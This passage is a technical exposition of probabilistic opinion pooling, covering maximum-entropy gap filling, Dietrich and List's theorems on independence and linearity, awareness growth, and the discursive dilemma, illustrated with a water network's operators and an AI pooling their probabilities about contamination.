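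The weakness appears when someone divides the cells more finely. Suppose the list separates two kinds of sensor fault, and neither source gives a probability for either kind. The operators' leftover 0.2 then covers three cells instead of two, so each gets 0.067, and Z as a whole rises from 0.1 to 0.133. With k kinds of fault, each source gives Z a probability of 0.2 · k/(k + 1).

| Kinds of sensor fault | Z for each source | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
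|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.224 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.430 |
| 100 | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.713 |

As the cells get finer, the linear pool's probability for Z approaches 0.2 and the geometric pool's approaches 1, although no source ever gives Z more than 0.2. This happens because each source gives almost no probability to the cell the other favours, and geometric pooling penalises any cell that one source considers very unlikely.

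Such splits normally don't affect linear pooling, but they can when missing probabilities are filled in first. Suppose replacing the sensors costs 12 and prevents a loss of 100 if they are faulty, so replacing them is worthwhile when the probability of Z is above 0.12. The linear pool puts Z below this threshold when the list has one kind of fault and above it when the list has two, so the decision changes from keeping the sensors to replacing them even though nobody has learned anything new about them.

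An AI makes this problem worse because its vocabulary can be very large. Suppose it gives 0.1 to a false reading and then divides that 0.1 among nine kinds of fault. Its own probability for Z stays the same. The operators still say only that contamination has a probability of 0.8, but the AI's finer division raises the probability ascribed to them for a false reading from 0.1 to 0.18.

Evidence can prevent this. If the operators know that 40% of past harmless alarms were false readings, the first step allows only distributions that divide the remaining 0.2 in that proportion, with 0.12 for Y and 0.08 for Z. Splitting Z then leaves its total at 0.08. Without such records, one can at least base the partition on the available acts before filling any gaps, so that distinctions with no practical importance have no effect.

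### Whether silence should count as an opinion

Jones raises another objection to the same procedure. Three experts each assess a different cell, at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.14. Their numbers add up to 1.04, so a tiny adjustment would make them coherent. But extending each expert's assessment by maximum entropy and then averaging gives 0.56, 0.21 and 0.23.

The result is no better when the reports are consistent with each other. If the experts report 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the pool is about 0.57, 0.22 and 0.22, even though one distribution matches all three reports exactly. Only one expert gave a probability for the first cell, which was 0.8, but the procedure filled in 0.45 for each of the other two.

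Whether that is a mistake depends on why the sources were silent. If they are three specialists who each keep to their own field, they are leaving the other cells to their colleagues, and keeping their numbers, as the coherent approximation does, is consistent with that. If they are three people who have each thought about the whole situation and formed a definite opinion on only one part of it, they may be doubtful about the 0.8. The reports look identical in both cases, so someone has to ask the sources why they left the other cells blank.

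Pettigrew defends maximum entropy for pooling that treats the group as an agent with its own opinions. One example is a textbook that presents the view of a scientific community. Its author has a duty to the scientists not to attribute to them opinions they don't hold, and to readers not to present invented opinions as expert ones. If pooling forces the author to ascribe some probabilities to the community, they should be the least opinionated ones possible. Another example is legal liability. A driver may be quite sure that a pedestrian will step aside when the horn sounds, but a court asks what a cautious person would have done, and Pettigrew takes this to cover cautious beliefs as well as cautious actions.

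The defence is reasonable for those purposes, but an AI deciding whether to replace a sensor needs accurate numbers, and the defence does not show that the filled-in numbers are likely to be accurate. Pettigrew leaves open whether the method also suits cases where the aim is only to summarise several people's views. An even spread is also unopinionated only relative to a list of cells, since assigning 0.18 to a false reading is as definite an opinion about Z as assigning 0.1.

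### Leaving the gaps open

One can also leave the missing probabilities unspecified. The operators' 0.8 for contamination then represents every distribution consistent with it, so Z can have any probability from 0 to 0.2. The AI's numbers are treated the same way. Averaging every distribution in one set with every distribution in the other gives 0.4 to 0.5 for X, the same for Y, and 0 to 0.2 for Z. These ranges don't depend on how many kinds of sensor fault are listed.

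Other ways to combine the sets do worse. If we keep only the distributions that both sources allow, none are left here, because no distribution can give 0.8 to both X and Y. If we keep every distribution that either source allows, adding a source can enlarge the set but never narrow it.

A belief function records ignorance differently, by giving weight to sets of cells as well as to single cells. The operators would put 0.8 on X and 0.2 on "Y or Z", without dividing the 0.2. The belief in Z is then 0, the weight on Z alone, and its plausibility is 0.2, the total weight on every set that contains Z. Supporters of belief functions object that a single probability cannot distinguish uncertainty from ignorance. Predd and colleagues reply that a judge can express ignorance by not answering, and that the coherent approximation allows for this.

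The usual way to combine belief functions, Dempster's rule, multiplies the weights and gives each product to the overlap of the two sets:

- X with "X or Z": 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16 for X;
- "Y or Z" with Y: 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16 for Y;
- "Y or Z" with "X or Z": 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04 for Z;
- X with Y: 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64, which has no overlap.

The rule discards the contradictory weight, 0.64 of the total, and rescales the rest, which gives 0.444, 0.444 and 0.111. Splitting Z does not affect this result either. But the rule assumes that the two sources' evidence is independent, and when the sources contradict each other this much, it seems wiser to find out why than to rescale what is left.

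An AI that leaves a missing probability open may be unable to choose between acts. If the probability of Z can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, keeping the sensors has an expected loss of 0 to 20, and replacing them costs 12, so neither act is better under every distribution in the set. An AI that acts only when one option is better under every distribution would do nothing, which means keeping the sensors. A rule that looks only at the worst case would replace them, but it fills the gap with the most pessimistic number available by treating the probability of Z as 0.2.

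A range can still show that a gap is harmless. If replacing the sensors cost 25, keeping them would be better throughout.

### Possibilities the source had not thought of

So far we have assumed that the operators knew about false readings but didn't give them a probability. They may instead never have considered the possibility. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who assigns 50% to rain tomorrow and 50% to sunshine, and then realises that it might be misty. To give mist some probability, they must lower at least one of the original numbers. Philosophers and economists call becoming aware of a new possibility "awareness growth".

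Extension Invariance is risky when a source may not have considered every explanation. If the operators give 0.4 to contamination and 0.6 to harmless change because they think those are the only explanations, their numbers leave 0 for a false reading. Filling in that 0 would treat them as certain about a possibility they have never considered. Linear pooling with equal weights would then halve the AI's probability for a false reading, and geometric pooling would reduce it to 0.

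Ordinary conditioning can't help, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities that a person already recognises. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this case called "reverse Bayesianism". When a new possibility appears, the probabilities of the old ones stay in the same proportion to each other. If the operators assign a probability of 0.2 to a false reading, contamination falls from 0.4 to 0.32 and harmless change from 0.6 to 0.48, which keeps their ratio at 2:3. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, so the operators still need to supply that number.

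Critics of the rule include Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson. Mahtani objects that the rule can give conflicting instructions, depending on how one describes the old possibilities. Suppose the only harmful microbe the operators know of is E. coli. They give it a probability of 0.3, so they also give 0.3 to microbial contamination, and they give 0.7 to everything else. Then they hear about a parasite called Cryptosporidium and give it 0.1.

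| | E. coli | Cryptosporidium | Any microbe | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.3 | not considered | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Keeping E. coli in proportion | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Keeping "any microbe" in proportion | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Both revisions are coherent, and each preserves a 3:7 ratio that the operators held. Which one is right depends on their reasons. The second row is more natural if they recognised signs of E. coli in particular, and the third if they saw signs of microbes in general and named the only one they knew.

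A new possibility can also undermine the evidence for an old one. Suppose the operators suspect contamination more than a burst main because the chlorine reading dropped, and then learn that this type of sensor sometimes reads low for no reason. A main could have burst while the sensor misread, so the low reading is now weaker evidence for contamination over a burst main. The ratio between their probabilities should therefore change, which a rule that fixes the ratio in advance doesn't allow.

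The operators should therefore be asked again whenever the AI's list contains a possibility they may not have known about, particularly if their own numbers already add up to one. They should reconsider all their answers, because asking only for the missing number would mean assuming that the others still stand. If they knew of the possibility and left it blank, asking again is worthwhile only if different values within the range their numbers allow would lead to different decisions. Whoever asks should find out whether the operators have no view or are leaving the matter to the AI, and should get the probability of a false reading as a whole before listing any kinds of sensor fault, since a longer list would push the answer up.

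## Choosing a pooling rule when the events are not closed under "and" and "or"

Once the operators and the AI both have probabilities for every event on a list, they need a rule for pooling those probabilities. McConway's argument for averaging assumes that the list is closed under "and" and "or". Operators' lists rarely are, because closing a list of five independent events adds billions more.

Dietrich and List therefore ask which rules remain acceptable when an agenda need only contain the negation of each event on it. The answer depends on how the events are logically connected. In general, more connections leave fewer acceptable rules, and adding a single event can leave only linear pooling.

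### Independence and neutrality

A pooling rule satisfies independence if the pooled probability of each event depends only on the sources' probabilities for that event. For F, the proposition that the water is contaminated, there must be some function D_F such that

P(F) = D_F(P₁(F), P₂(F)).

A pooling rule may use different functions for different events. If it uses the same function for every event, the rule is neutral. Linear pooling is the neutral rule whose function is a weighted average.

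A rule can be independent without being neutral. Suppose the agenda contains F, B ("a main has burst") and their negations. The AI may be the better judge of contamination and the operators the better judge of burst mains. The rule could then give the AI a weight of 0.7 for F and 0.3 for B. Neither event implies anything about the other, so any pair of pooled probabilities for F and B is coherent.

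### Four ways to preserve a consensus

Independence alone would allow a rule that ignores the sources and always returns the same numbers. Dietrich and List therefore add a requirement about certainty, which comes in several strengths:

- **Consensus preservation.** If every source gives probability 1 to an event on the agenda, so does the pool.
- **Implicit consensus preservation.** The same holds for events off the agenda when the sources' numbers imply certainty. Sources that are certain of F are also certain of "F or B".
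- **Consensus compatibility.** If every source's numbers leave room for certainty about some event, on or off the agenda, the pool's numbers must leave room for it too.
- **Conditional consensus compatibility.** If every source could be certain of one event given another, such as F given B, the pool must allow that certainty. The same applies to any finite set of conditional certainties that every source could hold at once.

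On an algebra, all four consensus conditions are equivalent. On smaller agendas, consensus compatibility is stronger than the conditional version, which is stronger than plain consensus preservation. None of Dietrich and List's theorems uses the implicit version.

They impose the two compatibility conditions as a precaution, because sources may hold unreported beliefs and the pool should not contradict a belief that all of them might share.

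This precaution rules out the separate weights for F and B. Suppose the operators give 0.3 to both events and the AI gives 0.6 to both. The operators and the AI could each be certain that contamination occurs if and only if a main bursts. But the separate weights give 0.51 for F and 0.39 for B, and the two probabilities would have to be equal to be consistent with that certainty.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the sources believe. If none of them thinks the two events always go together, the rule overrides no one's opinion, and the different weights may well make the pool more accurate. It is then better to ask the sources about the connection than to protect an opinion they might not hold. Plain consensus preservation is much harder to object to, and the separate weights satisfy it.

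### Thresholds on a single scale

An agenda is nested if we can choose one event from each event-negation pair and order the chosen events so that each implies the next. Dietrich (2013), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, gives the example of a bank's board considering whether prices will grow by at most k percent, for several values of k. An agenda about whether the activation of an AI's feature is above various thresholds is also nested, because an activation above 0.7 is also above 0.5.

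On a nested agenda, Dietrich and List show that one can average the sources' probabilities for each "at most" event and then square the result. The corresponding "more than" event gets whatever is left. Suppose the events concern the level of a contaminant:

| | At most 1 | At most 2 | More than 1 | More than 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| AI | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
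| Linear pool | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Squared average | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The last row is coherent because squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and keeps probabilities in the same order. The rule also satisfies independence and even consensus compatibility. For example, if both sources' probabilities allow certainty that the level is not between 1 and 2, each source gives "at most 1" and "at most 2" the same probability, and so does the pool. But the rule is not neutral, because it turns an average of 0.5 into 0.25 for an "at most" event and 0.75 for a "more than" event.

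Squaring is still a poor rule. If both sources gave 0.5 to "at most 1", it would return 0.25, which the consensus conditions allow because they apply only to certainties. Squaring is equivalent to drawing two levels independently from the averaged distribution and keeping the higher one. Operators who worry about high levels can reflect that in the values they assign to outcomes, without distorting the probabilities.

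Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a stricter requirement, local unanimity preservation, under which the pool must keep any probability that all the sources share. This excludes squaring but not every non-linear rule. For example, it allows taking the geometric average of the "at most" probabilities, which gives √(0.4 · 0.6), or 0.49, for "at most 1" and leaves 0.51 for "more than 1". Starting from the "more than" events would swap the two figures, so someone would have to justify the choice of starting point.

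Adding one more question removes this freedom. Suppose the new event is "the level is between 1 and 2", and both sources give it 0.3. Subtracting the squared averages for the two thresholds gives it a pooled probability of 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39. If both sources had instead given 0 to "at most 1" and 0.3 to "at most 2", they would still give the range 0.3, but its pooled probability would be 0.09. The pooled probability therefore depends on more than the sources' probabilities for the range, which breaks independence. The enlarged agenda contains every event that can be built from three cells, except the certain and impossible ones, so only linear pooling satisfies both independence and consensus preservation.

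### How logical connections narrow the choice

Dietrich and List's other types of agenda have more connections between events:

- **Non-nested.** One cannot arrange the events in a single order of implication. F and B with their negations are an example.
- **Non-simple.** Some set of three or more events is inconsistent, although it becomes consistent if one removes any of them. F, B and "not both" form such a set.
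- **Path-connected.** One can get from any event to any other through a chain of implications, using other events on the agenda as extra premises. These premises must be consistent with the starting event, and also with the negation of the event one reaches. Take an agenda of ranges for a level. "Between 0 and 1" implies "between 0 and 3", which together with "between 2 and 4" implies "between 2 and 3".
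- **Partitional.** The agenda contains a partition with at least three cells, such as contamination, harmless change and false reading.

Every path-connected agenda is non-simple, and every non-simple agenda is non-nested, setting aside agendas that contain only the certain and impossible events. The theorems state what a rule must be like if it satisfies independence and one of the consensus conditions:

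| Agenda | Consensus condition | The rule must be |
|---|---|---|
| Non-nested | Consensus compatibility | Neutral |
| Non-nested, with more than four events that are neither certain nor impossible | Consensus compatibility | Linear |
| Non-nested | Conditional consensus compatibility | Neutral |
| Non-simple | Conditional consensus compatibility | Linear |
| Path-connected | Consensus preservation | Neutral |
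| Path-connected and partitional | Consensus preservation | Linear |

For finite agendas, all these results except the last also hold in reverse, so if the agenda is not of the type listed, some rule satisfies both requirements without being neutral or linear. In the last case, some agendas that are not partitional also force linearity, but Dietrich and List leave open which ones.

The size condition excludes the four-event agenda of F, B and their negations. For that agenda, Dietrich and List's counterexample is a rule that ignores every source but one and replaces each of that source's probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 with 0.5. It is useless but passes the formal tests. The rule fails once the agenda contains a third independent event, such as a pump failure. A source that gives 1/3 to each of the three events could be certain that exactly one of them is true. The rule changes each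 1/3 to 0.5, and nobody could be certain of that while giving 0.5 to each event.

Another of their examples shows why path-connectedness alone does not make a rule linear. Suppose there are four possible causes of an alarm, and every question on the agenda asks whether the cause is one of a particular pair. Let m be the average probability of a pair, and set its pooled probability to

4(m − ½)³ + ½.

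This rule is neutral and coherent, and it preserves consensus. But suppose every source gives the four causes probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The pooled probabilities of the pairs then imply a probability of 0.1875 for the first cause, which every source had ruled out. Consensus preservation allows this because no question on the agenda is about a single cause. Requiring conditional consensus compatibility prevents it, and linear pooling is the only rule that meets that requirement.

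### Adding "F and B" to the list

Suppose the AI has an internal state that occurs exactly when both the water is contaminated and a main has burst, for example when soil gets into a broken pipe. If the operators add this state to the agenda, the agenda contains F, B, "F and B" and their negations.

Independence and plain consensus preservation alone require F to have the same pooling function as B. If both sources are certain of B, each gives "F and B" the same probability as F. The pool is then certain of B too, so it must also give "F and B" the same probability as F. Since the sources' probabilities for F could be anything, "F and B" must have the same pooling function as F. By the same argument with F and B swapped, it must also have the same function as B. The rule therefore cannot give the AI more weight on contamination and the operators more weight on burst mains.

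Squaring the averages for the three positive events is still possible at this stage, but it has an odd result. Suppose both sources are certain that exactly one of F and B has happened, though they disagree about which is more likely:

| | F | B | F and B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| AI | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear pool | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

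The squared averages give a probability of 0.5 to "neither F nor B", which both sources had excluded. They violate the conditional condition, because both sources are certain of B given that F is false, while the pool gives B a conditional probability of 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. They don't violate consensus preservation, because "F or B" is not on the agenda.

With "F and B" included, the agenda is non-simple, so the conditional condition forces linear pooling. The proof looks at sources that are certain of "F or B":

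1. Such a source divides its probability among three cases, in which only B is true, only F is true, or both are. These have the same probabilities as "not F", "not B" and "F and B", which are all on the agenda.
2. The conditional condition keeps the pool certain of "F or B" as well, so the pooled probabilities of these three events must also sum to one.
3. The agenda is non-nested, so the rule is neutral and uses a single function D. If x, y and z are the pairs of probabilities that the two sources give to the three events, then D(x) + D(y) + D(z) = 1.

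The equation holds however the sources divide their probability. The rest follows McConway's argument that only a weighted average adds up in this way.

When operators decide which of an AI's events to admit, they are therefore partly deciding on the pooling rule. Operators who want separate weights for F and B have a reason to leave "F and B" off the list. But then they have no pooled probability for it, and if F gets 0.51 and B gets 0.39, "F and B" could have any probability from 0 to 0.39.

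### Why yes-or-no answers lead to dictatorship

The same requirements have a much worse effect on sources that answer only "yes" or "no". In Dietrich's example, a central bank's board decides each question by majority vote. The last column of the table shows the average answer, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0.

| Question | First member | Second member | Third member | Majority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
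| Will there be inflation? | Yes | No | No | No | 0.33 |
| Will there be growth? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0.67 |
| Does growth imply inflation? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.67 |

The majority's three answers contradict each other. A chair who wants the board to predict inflation can therefore drop the question about inflation and ask only the other two. The board then accepts that there will be growth and that growth implies inflation, which commits it to predicting inflation even though two of its three members reject that prediction.

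Averaging probabilities prevents this trick. The two figures of 0.67 imply only that inflation has a probability of at least 0.33, and the board would have reached 0.33 by asking about inflation directly.

Yes-or-no answers are probabilities restricted to 0 and 1. If two sources answer differently, their weighted average lies strictly between 0 and 1 unless one source has all the weight. A linear rule that always returns 0 or 1 must therefore copy a single source, called a dictator. Dietrich and List combine their results with earlier work to show that any of their sets of conditions that requires linear pooling for probabilities requires a dictator for yes-or-no judgements.

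Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about ranking options belongs to this family, with an agenda made up of statements of the form "x is better than y". When people submit rankings of three or more options, independence and respect for unanimity lead to dictatorship. Linear pooling satisfies both conditions if people instead submit coherent probabilities about which ranking is correct, and a slightly stronger consensus condition makes it the only rule allowed.

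Dietrich proves that independence and implicit consensus preservation force dictatorship on most yes-or-no agendas. The result holds for groups of at least three people whenever the agenda is non-nested and has more than two pairs of an event and its negation. For yes-or-no judgements, implicit consensus preservation means that the group must always adopt some member's complete set of answers. This is already demanding, since it can require overriding the majority on individual questions.

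The difficulty returns if the AI turns the pooled probabilities into a list of accepted statements. Suppose contamination, harmless change and a false reading each have a pooled probability of 1/3, and the AI accepts any statement with a probability above 0.6. It will accept that the water is not contaminated, that there is no harmless change and that the reading is not false, because each of these statements has a probability of 2/3, but one of them must be wrong.

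*Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (Wang and Kim 2023) shows that a more sophisticated threshold would not solve this problem. It considers rules that judge each statement separately, respect unanimous certainty that a statement is true or that it is false, and accept every logical consequence of what they accept. With three or more sources, such a rule must be an "oligarchy", which accepts a statement only if every member of some fixed group is certain of it. This holds for path-connected agendas unless every statement is built from independent ones using only "not" and "if and only if". If the rule treats all sources alike, the group must include every source, so sources that are uncertain about everything would have no collective beliefs. An AI that chooses by expected value can avoid the problem by using the pooled probabilities directly instead of converting them into beliefs.

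### Is independence a reasonable requirement?

All these theorems assume independence, so they are only as convincing as that axiom. The axiom is most appealing when the questions are separate and natural. Elkin and Pettigrew, for example, consider a group that assesses whether a coin will land heads and whether the average global temperature will reach a new record. It would be strange if the group's probability for heads depended on what its members thought about the temperature. Pooling one question at a time is also easier to carry out.

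Independence also limits what someone can achieve by choosing the agenda, because adding or deleting other events cannot change F's pooled probability as long as F stays on the list. On an algebra this is equivalent to marginalisation, which geometric pooling violates. But independence would not have stopped the central bank's chair, because the board's majority vote already treats each question separately. The chair removes the question about inflation, and the answers to the other two questions then imply a different answer to it.

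The case is weaker for artificial compounds. Dietrich and List themselves find it implausible to pool "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase" without looking at what the sources think about blizzards and interest rates. Suppose both sources in the water network consider contamination and burst mains probabilistically independent:

| | F | B | F and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
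| AI | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Linear pool | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.08 |

If the events are independent, "F and B" should have probability 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.12. The pool gives 0.08, which would mean that each event makes the other less likely, and neither source believes that. According to Elkin and Pettigrew, a linear pool of two sources preserves a shared judgement of independence only if the sources agree about the probability of one of the events or one source has all the weight.

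Compounds are also hard to assess. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) restates one of the linearity theorems in the language of logic and illustrates it with three people's opinions on an ageing population (a), immigration policy (b) and tax revenue (c). The agenda consists of eight propositions, five of them compounds, and their negations. Although the paper requires coherent opinions, the second person's numbers contradict each other. This person gives 0.5 both to b and to "a and b", which leaves no probability for b without a. But they also give 0.25 to "b and c" and only 0.15 to "a and b and c", which leaves 0.10 for b and c without a. The averages over the three people happen to be coherent, so a reader who saw only the pool could not detect the mistake.

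Another objection is that independence usually conflicts with external Bayesianity. Linear pooling avoids the conflict when the sources agree on the probability of the evidence, and Gordienko and colleagues extend this exception to a series of discoveries. Suppose the sources agree on non-zero probabilities for a set of propositions closed under "and", and all new evidence comes from this set. Gordienko and colleagues call the set common ground. The sources still agree on it after each update, so pooling before or after updating gives the same result. In the example, all three people give a probability of 0.7 to a. After they learn that a is true, the pooled probability of b is 0.67 in either order. An AI and its operators might have common ground about how often routine events occur, but probably not about the evidence that matters most after an alarm.

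Dietrich and List (2014) conclude in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that one can justify linear pooling "procedurally" but not "epistemically". A committee may reasonably want a procedure that treats each question separately and resists some kinds of manipulation. But an AI deciding whether to close a valve mainly needs accurate probabilities, which independence does not ensure.

One response is to require independence only for the basic events. Dietrich (2003) suggested this for yes-or-no judgements in *Judgment aggregation*, and Dietrich and List later did the same for probabilities.

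### When the two lists differ

The theorems also assume that all sources have the same agenda. Pettigrew points out that real agendas may overlap a lot, a little or not at all, so one must first either complete them or cut them down to the events they share.

Cutting is simple but can discard most of the information. A rise of between 1 and 2 cm is the only event to which the climate scientists Xia and Yoaav both give a probability. A linear pool of their 0.3 and 0.5 gives 0.4, and their other answers go unused. Geometric pooling is impossible without a probability for the remaining cells.

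Cutting the list to the shared events rather than completing it can also change which pooling rules are available. Suppose the operators assess only F and B, while the AI also assesses "F and B". The shared list allows separate weights for F and B, but the completed list rules them out, even if the rule only has to satisfy plain consensus preservation.

Completing a list also weakens independence. If the operators give 0.2 to F and 0.5 to B, maximum entropy fills in 0.10 for "F and B", and averaging this with the AI's 0.06 gives 0.08. If the operators then lower their probability for B to 0.3, the filled-in number and the pooled probability both fall to 0.06. The pooled probability of "F and B" therefore depends on the operators' answer about B, so independence holds for the completed numbers but not for the answers the operators gave.

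## Pooling the premises or pooling the conclusion

Some events on a list follow from others. For example, harm to the water network's customers might require two things to go wrong at once. The operators and the AI can then pool their probabilities for the harm itself, or pool their probabilities for the two conditions and calculate the probability of harm from those. The results can differ greatly, even when each source's probabilities are coherent and every pooling step uses a plain average.

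### The discursive dilemma

The problem is easiest to see with votes. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, describe a university department that should give a candidate tenure only if the candidate is good enough at both teaching and research. Suppose three colleagues vote like this:

| | Good enough at teaching? | Good enough at research? | Tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First colleague | Yes | Yes | Yes |
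| Second colleague | Yes | No | No |
| Third colleague | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Under a premise-based procedure, the department votes on teaching and research and derives the tenure decision from those votes, so the candidate gets tenure. Under a conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on tenure and turns the candidate down. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to such cases in courts in 1986, and the problem is now called the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit stated it in formal logic and proved that no procedure can treat all voters alike and all propositions alike and still always give complete and consistent answers.

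### The same problem with probabilities

Let A be the proposition that a dangerous chemical has entered a main, and B the proposition that the main's emergency valve is stuck open. Customers come to harm only if both are true. The operators and the AI each consider A and B probabilistically independent, so each multiplies:

| | A | B | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| AI | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
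| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Pooling the conclusion gives a 0.09 probability of harm, while pooling the premises and multiplying gives 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. If harm would mean a loss of 100 and shutting down the main a loss of 15, the expected loss from leaving the main open is 9 with the first probability and 25 with the second. Shutting it down is therefore the better choice only if the premises are pooled.

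The gap has a simple general form. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be source i's probabilities for A and B, and let ā and b̄ be their averages over equally weighted sources. Write aᵢ as ā + (aᵢ − ā), write bᵢ in the same way, and multiply out. The cross terms disappear on averaging, because deviations from an average sum to zero. This leaves

average of aᵢbᵢ = ā · b̄ + average of (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄).

The left side is the conclusion-based result and ā · b̄ is the premise-based result, so the first minus the second is the covariance, across the sources, of the probabilities for the two premises. In the example, each source is 0.4 above the average on one premise and 0.4 below it on the other, so the covariance is −0.16, which equals 0.09 − 0.25.

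With two sources, the covariance equals (a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)/4. It is zero if they agree about either premise, and its size is never more than 0.25. It is positive if one source gives higher probabilities to both premises, and negative if each source gives a higher probability to a different premise. If the operators give 0.9 to both A and B and the AI gives 0.1 to both, their probabilities for harm are 0.81 and 0.01. The conclusion-based result is then 0.41 and the premise-based result is still 0.25, so the gap is +0.16. The gap has the opposite sign if either fault alone is enough for harm, because the probability of "A or B" is a + b − ab.

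The two results can differ by a large factor when there are many premises. Suppose harm requires ten independent faults, and the operators give each fault a probability of 0.9 while the AI gives each 0.5. Pooling the conclusion gives a probability of harm of 0.17, and pooling the premises gives 0.03.

### Whether the same source is right about both premises

Which figure is better depends on how the sources' mistakes are related. Suppose that for each premise one side has the right probability and the other is wrong, but nobody knows which. There are four cases:

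| Right about A | Right about B | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Operators | 0.09 |
| AI | AI | 0.09 |
| Operators | AI | 0.81 |
| AI | Operators | 0.01 |

The conclusion-based result is the average of the top two rows. It is correct if the same side must be right about both premises, perhaps because the other side's data feed has failed. The premise-based result is the average of all four rows. It is correct if each side is equally likely to be right about each premise, and being right about the chemical doesn't change a side's chance of being right about the valve.

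Sometimes we know which source is the better judge of each premise. If the operators have just tested the water and the AI monitors the valve's motor, the third row applies and the probability of harm is 0.81. A premise-based procedure can reach that figure by giving each source full weight on its own subject. A weighted average of the conclusions is 0.09 whatever the weights are, because both conclusions are 0.09.

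### How averaging destroys independence

One might hope to avoid the choice by pooling the sources' full distributions over the four combinations of A and B. Linear pooling gives:

| | B | Not B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Not A | 0.41 | 0.09 |

This reproduces the conclusion-based 0.09 but, like the earlier pool for contamination and burst mains, it contains a dependence that neither source believes in. In the pool, B has a probability of 0.5, which drops to 0.18 if A is true.

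The dependence arises because updating a linear pool changes its weights. If the chemical is found, the operators' weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which moves the pool towards their low probability for B. This shift is reasonable only if predicting A well is evidence of predicting B well.

The effect can be very small. In the example from Pennock and Wellman, one agent assigns the two events probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the other assigns them 0.8 and 0.6. The linear pool's probability for both events together is 0.365, whereas independence would require 0.3575.

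Geometric pooling preserves a shared judgement that two events are independent. Applied to the four combinations of A and B, it gives each a probability of 0.25, which agrees with the premise-based result. But Pennock and Wellman point out that independence can be lost when a third event depends on both. Suppose the operators think that A and B together would cause harm with probability 0.9, the AI puts this probability at 0.5, and both rule out harm otherwise. Geometric pooling over all the combinations of A, B and harm then gives "A and B" a probability of 0.230, while the product of its probabilities for A and B is 0.237. The two figures differ because the operators and the AI divide the case in which A and B are both true differently between harm and no harm, which lowers the pooled probability of that case.

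Christian Genest and Carl Wagner proved that the difficulty is general. When there are at least five possible situations, no rule can preserve every independence that the sources share, avoid dictatorship, and make the ratio between two situations' pooled probabilities depend only on the probabilities that the sources gave to those two. Genest and Wagner took this as a reason to stop requiring rules to preserve independence. Bradley, Dietrich and List disagree in *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (2014). In their view, the pool should keep two events independent if every expert thinks they are independent because neither affects the other and they share no cause. They see less reason to preserve an independence that merely happens to hold in everyone's numbers.

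### Applying the independence axiom only to premises

*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) applies the independence axiom only to the premises. Under this axiom, an event's pooled probability depends only on the sources' probabilities for that event, so the group pools the premises one by one. The pooled probability of any other event may depend on more than the sources' probabilities for that event, provided that the pooled probabilities are coherent.

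Dietrich and List give three reasons for keeping the axiom for premises. The first is that people form beliefs about compound events from their beliefs about basic events, so their answers about compound events add nothing once one knows their answers about the basic ones. This is plausible for the valve, although a source's other answers can also show that the source is unreliable. The second is that a group that wants to act as a rational agent should itself reason from premises to conclusions. The third holds by definition, because one can call an event a premise if its pooled probability ought to depend only on the sources' probabilities for it. This definition doesn't help one find such events, however.

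They also doubt that agreement on a conclusion always deserves respect. Following the economist Philippe Mongin, they say a consensus on a compound event may be "spurious", because people can agree on its probability for different reasons. The operators and the AI agree on 0.09 for opposite reasons, so their agreement is a weak argument for 0.09.

Theorems much like those for agendas then hold for the premises. The table shows what they imply for four lists of premises, each of which also includes the premises' negations. "Same function" means that the rule must be neutral but need not be linear.

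| Premises | Keep certainty about any event | Keep certainty about one premise given another | Keep certainty about premises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Same function | Same function | Functions may differ |
| A, B and a third, logically independent event | Linear | Same function | Functions may differ |
| CO₂ above a threshold; ice-free Arctic summers if it is; ice-free Arctic summers | Linear | Linear | Functions may differ |
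| The cells of a three-cell partition | Linear | Linear | Linear |

As with contamination and burst mains, only the last column allows separate weights for A and B, and there is another reason to settle for it. Suppose the operators are certain that A is true and B is false, while the AI is certain of the reverse. Both are certain that there will be no harm, but averaging their probabilities for each premise and multiplying the results gives harm a probability of 0.25. This breaks the requirement in the second column, because the operators were certain that B is false given A, and the AI gave A no probability. Anyone who multiplies averaged premises therefore has to accept that the pool can override a shared certainty about the conclusion.

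### What the second step has to assume

If the pooled probabilities of A and B are both 0.5, the probability of harm can be anything from 0 to 0.5. It is 0.25 only if A and B are independent. Dietrich and List do not specify what to assume about how the two events are related. The assumption can come from outside or from the sources' own views.

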